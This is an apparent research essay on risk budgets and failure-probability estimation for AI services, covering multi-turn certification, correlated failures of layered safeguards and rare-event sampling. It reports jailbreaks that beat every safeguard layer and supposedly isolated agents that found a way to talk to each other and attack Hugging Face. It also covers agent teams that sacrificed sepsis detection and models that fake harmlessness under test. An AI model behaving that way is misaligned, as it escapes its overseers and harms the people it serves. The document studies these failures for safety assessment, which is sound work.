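Under the simplest risk budget, a service would add up each query's probability of catastrophic failure and stop when the total reached a limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and each query has a 10⁻¹² probability of catastrophic failure. A service with 2.5 billion queries a day would have to close after four days. At 10⁻¹⁴ per query, it could run for 400 days. A more detailed budget would assign almost no risk to a request for a cover letter and much more to a question about growing a pathogen.

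Several proposals from 2026 divide up a budget this way. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies the aerospace limit of one failure per billion operating hours to a car's automatic emergency braking. It splits the limit among kinds of failure, weighting each by how often the car will meet the conditions that cause it. For each request to a language model, *RADE* (2026) assigns a separate probability to every class of failure. It weighs some failures against the system's benefits, but sets a fixed limit on severe harm that applies however large the benefits are.

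*CENTRY* (2026) divides the budget among a system's data, hardware and models. It warns that a system can meet its total while one component exceeds its share, because another uses less than its share.

It is hard to determine how much of the risk budget each query uses. A privacy filter can calculate this from the known formula for the noise, but a language model has no such formula. *CENTRY* uses a statistical model of a system's hidden condition to estimate how much of the budget the system is using, and updates the estimate as new data arrive. If the estimate for some kind of query is a thousand times too low, the running total will still look normal.

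A developer could count actual failures instead. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a budget based on the number of observed failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. For high-risk uses, it requires monitoring good enough to detect failures at a rate of 0.1%. This suits frequent, visible errors, but the count leaves out any failure the monitoring misses. For catastrophes, the count would stay at zero until the first one, and perhaps for some time afterwards, because a person who obtains a weapon design has a strong reason to keep it secret.

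It is also less clear when an AI service should stop. A privacy budget cannot be recovered once it is used, because attackers can keep old answers and combine them with new ones. But if an assistant has answered ten billion queries without a catastrophe, the next query is no more dangerous than the first. Closing the service then would keep to the limit the developer set at the start, but it would not respond to any new danger. A better reason to stop is evidence that the assumed value of p had been too low. For example, a filter might catch a weapon design that the developer had expected the model to refuse to produce.

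### What counts as one use

A budget also needs a unit, such as a token, a call or a message. Suppose someone hiding their purpose gives an agent a long research task in a single message. The agent works for a day, calls its language model 2,000 times and writes 500 tokens per call, or a million tokens in total. The table shows the risk from this task if the developer has promised a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per unit and failures are independent. The last row assumes that the service runs a million such tasks a year.

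| The promise is per | Units in this task | Risk of this task |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Model call | 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| User message, conversation or task | 1 | 10⁻¹² |
| Year of service | One millionth | 10⁻¹⁸ on average |

The same promise can therefore allow risks that differ by a factor of a trillion. "Query" is especially ambiguous for agents, because it could mean the user's single message or each of the 2,000 calls.

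A limit on the risk from each answer may not limit the risk from the whole task, because answers that are harmless individually can be catastrophic together. The agent might summarize published papers, compare suppliers, work out quantities and correct a faulty procedure. A reviewer could approve each of the 2,000 answers separately and still find that the finished file is a weapon design. The union bound does not cover this case. It limits only the chance that at least one answer fails, which could be zero even when the task ends in catastrophe.

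Privacy accounting avoids this problem because every answer that depends on the data uses some of the privacy budget, however harmless the answer looks. The employer's two counts would each use some of it. If only harmful answers used the budget, the agent's 2,000 steps would use none of it.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation. It points out that most safety mechanisms check each exchange separately, and proposes scoring the whole session instead. The score takes into account how far the conversation has drifted from where it began and how much sensitive information the answers have revealed in total.

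The task is a better unit than the model call for this agent, because it includes the finished file. It is also slower to test, since a day's work gives only one result for whole tasks, compared with 2,000 for single calls. Even the task may be too small a unit, because a careful attacker could divide the research among several accounts and combine the pieces outside the service. A limit on the whole service's risk over a year would cover that, but nobody can test a sample of years. In practice, a developer would have to test whole tasks, multiply the risk per task by the number of tasks expected in a year, and argue separately about harm that people assemble from several tasks.

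### Certifying whole conversations

Most methods for estimating rare failures deal with single queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) covers only single queries to limit computation, and notes that extending its method to conversations would require a model of how users respond to each answer. Such a model is hard to justify for attackers, who can respond however they like.

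Some researchers have certified conversations by sampling them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such tests and uses it to express an earlier method by Wang and colleagues. That method starts with a collection of questions meant to draw out harmful answers and links questions with similar meanings. The questions for each conversation come from a random path along these links. After running many conversations, the testers calculate a limit, with a stated confidence, on the probability that a conversation contains a harmful answer.

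The method treats each conversation as one result, so the conversations have to be independent of one another, but the answers within a conversation can depend on one another in any way. The limit applies only to conversations drawn from that collection of questions, so it may not hold for a person who invents a new approach after each refusal. The method also counts a conversation as harmful only if at least one answer in it is harmful, so it would count a conversation like the research task as safe, even though the answers are harmful in combination.

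In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for a lower bound on the probability that a conversation stays safe for k turns, however an attacker adapts within certain rules. If the next turn is safe with probability at least 0.95 from any safe point in the conversation, all k turns are safe with probability at least 0.95^k. This bound is 0.60 for 10 turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. It stays above 0.9 for only two turns.

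Liu and colleagues prove that no better limit is possible without further assumptions, because in some systems every turn is an independent risk of the same size. They therefore add an assumption, called safety persistence, that each turn has a probability of at least β of leaving the conversation safe and preserving a fixed share of its distance from unsafe states. The probability that the conversation stays safe for k turns is then at least β^k, and by the union bound it is also at least 1 − k(1 − β). With β = 0.98, the conversation has at least a 0.9 probability of staying safe for five turns. Liu and colleagues compare this with a system whose turns are each safe with probability 0.9, where the same guarantee lasts one turn.

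The comparison makes persistence look more helpful than it is. A turn that leaves the conversation safe and preserves its distance from danger is also a safe turn, so β cannot be higher than the true worst-case probability of a safe turn. If β is 0.98, that probability must be at least 0.98, and multiplying it over the turns would give a result at least as good. The persistence assumption can improve the limit only when the figure it replaces was too pessimistic.

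The certificate also covers only a narrow kind of attack. In the main experiments, the attacker could change up to five characters in each reference message. Real attackers often use methods the certificate doesn't cover, such as Crescendo, which moves a conversation towards a forbidden topic in small, plausible steps. Liu and colleagues tested a Crescendo-style attack on six models, and all six stayed safe more often than the certified limit required. But the researchers judged safety mainly by looking for refusal phrases and words from a list of unsafe terms, which could easily miss harmful content whose individual parts look ordinary.

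The failure probabilities that these certificates can guarantee are also far higher than a large service needs. By the union bound, keeping the risk of a 20-turn conversation to one in a trillion would require a failure probability of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per turn. Liu and colleagues used 100 samples for each group of similar conversation states, which is enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 20% but far too few to establish a rate near one in a trillion.

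## Copies and safeguards that fail together

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the same assistant, and each deployment has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The union bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 100%, which is uninformative. The actual chance depends on whether the deployments fail for separate reasons or for the same one.

Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If every failure comes from a single shared cause that affects all the deployments, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected number of catastrophes is 1 in both cases.

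| Catastrophes in the year | Chance if independent | Chance with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| At least 6 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| At least 10 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

Independent failures are worse than a shared cause if even one catastrophe is unacceptable, because they make at least one about 630 times as likely. The shared cause is worse if harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a country's emergency services might cope with one attack but not with hundreds in the same week.

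Independent failures also give people time to react. After the first one, the other 999 companies can switch their assistants off. A shared cause may leave no time to react, although it doesn't always make all the assistants fail at once. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand describes gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time.

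A good record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures are dependent. If each of 1,000 deployments had a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and failures were independent, the chance of a year without any catastrophe would be about one in 23,000. If one shared cause made them all fail together, that chance would be 99%, so a clean year would be very little evidence that the risk was lower than 1%.

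### What copies of a model share

Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to the same cause. To find coupling factors, analysts look for similarities between components, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures.

Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and often similar prompts from the developer. So a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and it can reach thousands of people through a single post. Copies that work as agents may also read one another's messages, so a malicious instruction can spread among them.

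However, copies with the same weights do not always fail together. Model A's failures come from random sampling, so its copies fail independently. Copies of Model B all fail on the same bad query, and the hypothetical model that waits for 2032 would change its behaviour in every deployment that year.

### Models from different companies

Models from different companies don't share weights, but they still make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models tend to make more similar errors if they come from the same company, have the same architecture or are of similar size. Even after controlling for these factors, more accurate models had more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and question difficulty explained little of it. This is a problem for methods that depend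 on consensus among models, because the most capable models may be the least independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as reasons. Some of the correlation would exist even without these similarities, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

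In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents worked from.

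Diversity still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. About two thirds of all possible trios never failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a majority vote among programs from five models achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given.

### The beta-factor model

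Shared causes of failure weaken layered safeguards with no compensating benefit, because a dangerous request gets through only if every layer misses it. Suppose an assistant has trained refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each misses 1% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss one dangerous request in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a code language that none of them understands. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of dangerous requests, or one in a thousand. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Let m be the miss rate of each layer, k the number of layers and β the fraction of misses that come from the shared cause. Then

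Pr[all layers miss] ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)^k

Suppose each of k = 3 layers fails with probability m = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures hit every layer at once. Shared failures then defeat all three layers about one time in a thousand, while separate failures coincide less than one time in a million. Adding layers reduces only the second risk, so ten layers would be almost no better than three. Cutting β to 0.01 would reduce the total risk to about one in ten thousand, which is still a hundred times the one in a million for three fully independent layers.

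The beta factor is still the default way to handle common-cause failures in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Rausand describes the standard's checklist of about 40 questions about topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make safety decisions and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. These ranges describe industrial equipment and are a poor guide to AI safeguards, because an attacker will look for requests that all the layers miss.

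The model also assumes that a shared cause defeats every component, but a real shared cause might defeat only two layers out of three. This assumption matters more in large groups. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares six models of shared failure, all set to have the same dependence between any two components. With 30 components and a pairwise β of 50%, the average number that failed in the first incident ranged from about 2 to 15 across the models. Testing copies of an assistant in pairs would therefore not tell a developer how many of 1,000 might fail together.

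Layers can fail together without sharing a defect, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 10% of dangerous requests are hard, each layer independently misses a tenth of those, and no layer ever misses an easy one. Each layer still misses 1% of dangerous requests overall, but all three miss the same request one time in ten thousand, instead of the one in a million expected if their misses were independent across all dangerous requests.

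### Measuring a stack of safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

| Safeguards | Missed separately | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
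|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the result for the two judges corresponds to a β of about 46%. The rules and the judge were nearly independent, presumably because matching patterns in text is different from asking a model for its opinion. Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

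The evidence that the rules and the judge fail nearly independently includes only seven cases that both missed, so the true rate of joint misses could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Their failures were less independent on a set of unfamiliar actions, where the rules alone missed about half. Yang did not test an attacker who adapts to the safeguards and warns developers not to treat the result as protection against one.

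### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also layer training methods intended to give a model good goals. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) asked which of these methods would fail under the same conditions. They used the existing literature to judge whether each of seven techniques was vulnerable to each of seven failure modes.

Three techniques that fit easily into current training turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if:

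- capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps;
- the model learns early in training to fake good behaviour;
- narrow training on something like insecure code makes the model misbehave broadly;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai found that debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only failure mode the two techniques clearly share is the last one on the list. Two other proposals avoid more of the failure modes, but they would probably be too expensive or reduce performance too much for companies to adopt them voluntarily.

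Dung and Mai call their study exploratory, and it relies on argument, not experiments. Their argument can't be used to estimate β, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception, for example, and still differ in which deceptive models they catch. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety testing, which a safety case could use to catch the failures of training.

### Agents that influence each other

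In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

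A safety case that gave each agent an independent 1% chance of joining an attack would have predicted about 12 attackers among those 1,200 agents. Communication also let the agents achieve things that none could have achieved alone, so a failure rate measured on isolated agents would no longer have applied. The union bound does not require independence, but it would still have given a wrong answer because the per-agent failure probability p was wrong.

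Agents can also make each other less safe when they are working together as intended. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same programming tasks. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

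Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaves on another task.

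Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

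Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The study covered only Claude models, but it gives developers a reason not to count nine agents as nine layers of protection or multiply miss rates measured on agents working alone.

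### Arguing for independence

Even if the layers don't fail independently, all of them together can't miss more often than the best layer alone, so three layers that each miss 1% will jointly miss at most 1%. Anyone who claims a lower figure in a safety case has to explain why the layers would not fail together.

The explanation could list possible shared causes, such as a new jailbreak, a gap in the training data, a faulty update or a stolen password. For each cause, the developer would identify a layer that should keep working and show that it does. For separate deployments, the developer could release updates in stages, so that a faulty one reaches a few customers first.

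Testers can check whether two layers fail independently by sending the second layer 100 requests that the first has missed. If each layer misses 1% of requests and they are independent, the second should miss about one of these. If β, the fraction of each layer's failures that are shared, is 0.1, it will miss about 11. That result would refute independence, and so would a jailbreak that beats every layer or a message between supposedly isolated agents. Catching all 100 would be weaker evidence for independence, because a layer that misses 3% of such requests would still do so about 5% of the time. The testers should also include people who attack all the layers at once and adapt as they learn.

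Developers can also overestimate how often safeguards fail together. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, have discussed revising their guidance on common-cause failures, partly because uncertainty in the models can lead to exaggerated estimates of the danger and distort decisions. In Yang's test, adding fixed rules to an AI judge cut the share of missed actions from 10.5% to 1.3%. A developer who assumed that all safeguards fail together would see no point in adding those rules.

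## Evidence for very small probabilities

The calculations so far have assumed a value for p. A large chatbot needs a p of about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep a year's risk at 1%. Testing a system many times and finding no failures works well as evidence for values of p down to about one in a million. For smaller values, testers need either an impractical amount of testing or a method that gets more information from each test than whether the model passed.

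### The rule of three

Suppose testers send N independent queries, drawn from the same population as real use, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

If N tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred clean tests support a limit of 1%, and three million support a limit of one in a million. Raising the confidence level increases the limit only modestly, to 4.6/N at 99% and 6.9/N at 99.9%. If one of the N tests fails, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/N, and testers need 58% more tests, with no further failures, to reach the limit they would have had without the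 failure.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support the aerospace limit of one failure per billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A limit of 10⁻¹⁴ per query needs 300 trillion queries without a failure, which is about 330 years of ChatGPT's traffic at its mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day. Someone also has to check every answer, and if the checker misses half of the failures, the limit those queries support doubles to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

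### The arguments of 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, makes a general argument from this arithmetic. Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but even 10,000 copies would need 34 years to support the aerospace limit. If the software changed during that time, the earlier results might no longer apply.

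Butler and Finelli also considered the popular shortcut of building several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. If each of three versions fails with probability 10⁻³ per hour and they fail independently, all three fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁹. Testers could establish the rate for each version in about four months. But a shared fault that strikes once in 100 million hours would make the system fail ten times as often as the target allows, and testers would wait more than 11,000 years on average to see it. Confirming that the versions are independent enough therefore takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly.

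Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a clean record says about the future. Using Bayes' rule, they started from an assessor's prior belief about the failure rate. Take an assessor with no initial opinion, who considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After N clean tests, this assessor should believe that

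Pr[the next m queries are all clean] = (N + 1)/(N + m + 1)

After N clean tests, the chance that the next m queries are all clean is about one half when m is about as large as N. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has about an even chance of running for another year without failing, which is much less assurance than most people would take from that record. After a billion clean tests, the chance that the next trillion queries are all clean is about 0.1%.

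### What a prior belief can add

Most assessors know enough to have an initial opinion. For example, an assessor might think there is a 50% chance that a model's developers have removed a failure so thoroughly that it will never occur in practice. How much this helps depends on what the assessor believes about the case where they have not.

If the assessor spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, a million clean tests lower the probability that the model can fail at all from one half to about one in a million. The drop is this large because most of those values would have produced a failure almost immediately.

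Now suppose that a second assessor puts the other 50% on a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A model with that rate passes a million tests 99.9% of the time, so passing them barely changes the probability that the model can fail, which stays at about 50%. The probability of at least one failure over the next trillion queries is also about 50%. Both assessors were equally optimistic at the start and saw the same results, but their conclusions differ by a factor of 500,000, only because they gave different initial probabilities to failure rates too small for the tests to detect.

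A prior still lets assessors count evidence from outside the tests, such as the record of similar systems, the quality of the development process or a mathematical proof about part of the design. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed these sources and concluded that even together they could not justify a figure near 10⁻⁹ before a system entered service. Most of these kinds of evidence are weaker for language models, because developers have only a few years' experience with them and no specification to check them against.

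### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

One way to get more out of a test is to measure the query's elicitation probability instead of sampling a single answer. A query that produces a harmful answer one time in ten thousand will almost certainly pass a single test. But it is a warning that among many similar queries, some may fail much more often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned such warnings into a forecast of how bad the worst of many thousands of queries will be. Their method has four steps:

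1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to an elicitation score, −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.6 when p is one in a million, −2.2 when p is one in ten thousand and 0.4 when p is one half.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back to a probability.

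The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. The score then rises by about 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending the line gives 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer whose riskiest query in a test of 1,000 elicited the behavior once in 10,000 attempts would expect the riskiest of 100,000 user queries to elicit it about once in 60.

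Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and calculated the probability that the model would reply to each query with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

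Over all the combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 on average, even if every forecast in the 72% was wrong by a full factor of ten.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Those from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, were too low 72% of the time. The bell curve mostly describes ordinary queries, but the dangerous queries are the extreme ones.

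The researchers used the harmful sentence as a stand-in because its probability takes little compute to calculate, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query and searched them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, with 100,000 different sets of developer instructions in place of hostile queries.

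These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody could check this in advance. The extrapolation fails if some rare kind of query behaves differently from the rest. Model B, whose failures all come from one query in a billion, would score minus infinity on every query in a test of 1,000, so there would be no line to fit. The forecasts also depend on future users drawing their queries from the same distribution as the testers, which attackers have no reason to do.

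### Sampling from an unsafe version

Step one of that method requires many samples if the elicitation probability is small and the harmful answer can take any form. For example, measuring how often a model gives an answer that appears once in ten thousand samples takes tens of thousands of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces this number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The researchers draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference.

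Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a fixed query, and let U(x) be the probability that the unsafe version does. The estimate from k answers drawn from the unsafe version is

estimated p = (1/k) × the sum of P(x)/U(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully with probability 10⁻⁴, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Five hundred samples from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Five hundred from the unsafe version would contain about 100, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 10⁻⁴.

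The researchers tested the method on five open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also drew 10,000 ordinary answers to each question, which show that a single harmless answer is little evidence that a model won't give a harmful one. The table gives the share of questions that drew a harmful answer.

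| Model | In the single answer built from the likeliest words | At least once in 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but Llama-3.1-8B is clearly worse in the second. A developer who tests only one answer per question could therefore choose the less safe model.

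Rewording a question had a surprisingly large effect on the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Another model generated 25 paraphrases of each question, which were not designed to trick the target model. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the riskiest paraphrase, a 300-million-fold increase. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore almost no evidence about other wordings of the same request.

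The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹² is also somewhat doubtful, because nobody has checked whether the method is accurate for probabilities near one in a trillion. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples. If none of them fails, the rule of three shows only that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many runs, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose 90% of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version produces only once in a million samples. With 1,000 samples per run, 99.9% of runs would miss that kind entirely and give an estimate of about a tenth of the true risk. The remaining runs would give estimates that are far too high, which keeps the average correct. A tester who does one run will almost certainly get the low estimate and have no way to tell from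 the data that it is wrong.

The method also needs access to the model's weights and uses another model to classify which answers are harmful. Its estimates can replace the fixed sentence in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. The researchers tested such a forecast on 7,725 paraphrased questions, using 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the paraphrases at random, which put rewordings of the same question on both sides.

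### Small models with known answers

To test whether a method can estimate a one-in-a-billion probability, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. Wu and Hilton created such cases with language models of one, two and four layers, small enough to run billions of times. They generated random text of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. For each kind of text, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

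Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs. They searched for text that made the target token more likely, sampled that text more often and corrected for the oversampling. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its output. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

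Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and all the methods beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to pursue the activation methods, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, and sometimes that can't be done. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input with a particular hash is hopeless, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy because the outputs are spread as evenly as random numbers.

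Parulekar and Liu pointed out a weakness in this comparison. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and added a new method based on multilevel splitting.

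Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ could be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. The method works on activations:

1. Record the model's activations on ordinary inputs and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Draw a population of artificial activations from this distribution. Score each by how close the target token comes to being the top choice.
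3. Set a threshold that only some of the population reach, and record what fraction reach it.
4. Discard the rest, copy the survivors to replace them, and move the copies around at random without letting any fall back below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token is the top choice, then multiply the recorded fractions together.

The new method largely avoided estimates of zero. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best, because it tends to overestimate.

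The method's main weakness is the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to tails that did not match those of the real activations, and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. The measured probabilities used to check the estimates are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency can easily be off by half. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and "not a formal safety-certification method". No one has tried the method on a modern language model, or on harm that takes more than one token.

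### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without running the model on any inputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Center, gives the example of a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 different features are all unusually strong. If each feature is that strong one time in a hundred, and the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. As with layered safeguards, a shared cause could raise the probability to as much as one in a hundred.

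The center argues that the estimates could be useful even if they were not very accurate. A harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. A model that was only pretending to be harmless would choose such a plan whenever it mistook a test for the real world, so its probability of catastrophe would be much higher. An estimator would only have to be accurate enough to detect that difference.

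In 2024 this approach had not yet beaten importance sampling. Hilton said in his 2025 talk that the team had moved to simpler networks, where it could make progress on the theory. The center set a new goal in *Competing with sampling*, which is that analysing a network should always give estimates at least as good as those from running it on random inputs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for one class of networks. (This is Wilson Wu, not Hilton's co-author Gabriel Wu.) The networks are untrained multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of network, with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs, which is a bell curve, and uses the weights to calculate the distribution's mean and spread at each layer. It also calculates further numbers, called cumulants, that describe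 how far the distribution has moved away from a bell curve. At the last layer, this gives an estimate of the average output.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, and that the ratio between the two grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof applies to a particular class of networks when the target accuracy is high, and it covers the average over random weights, not every network. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

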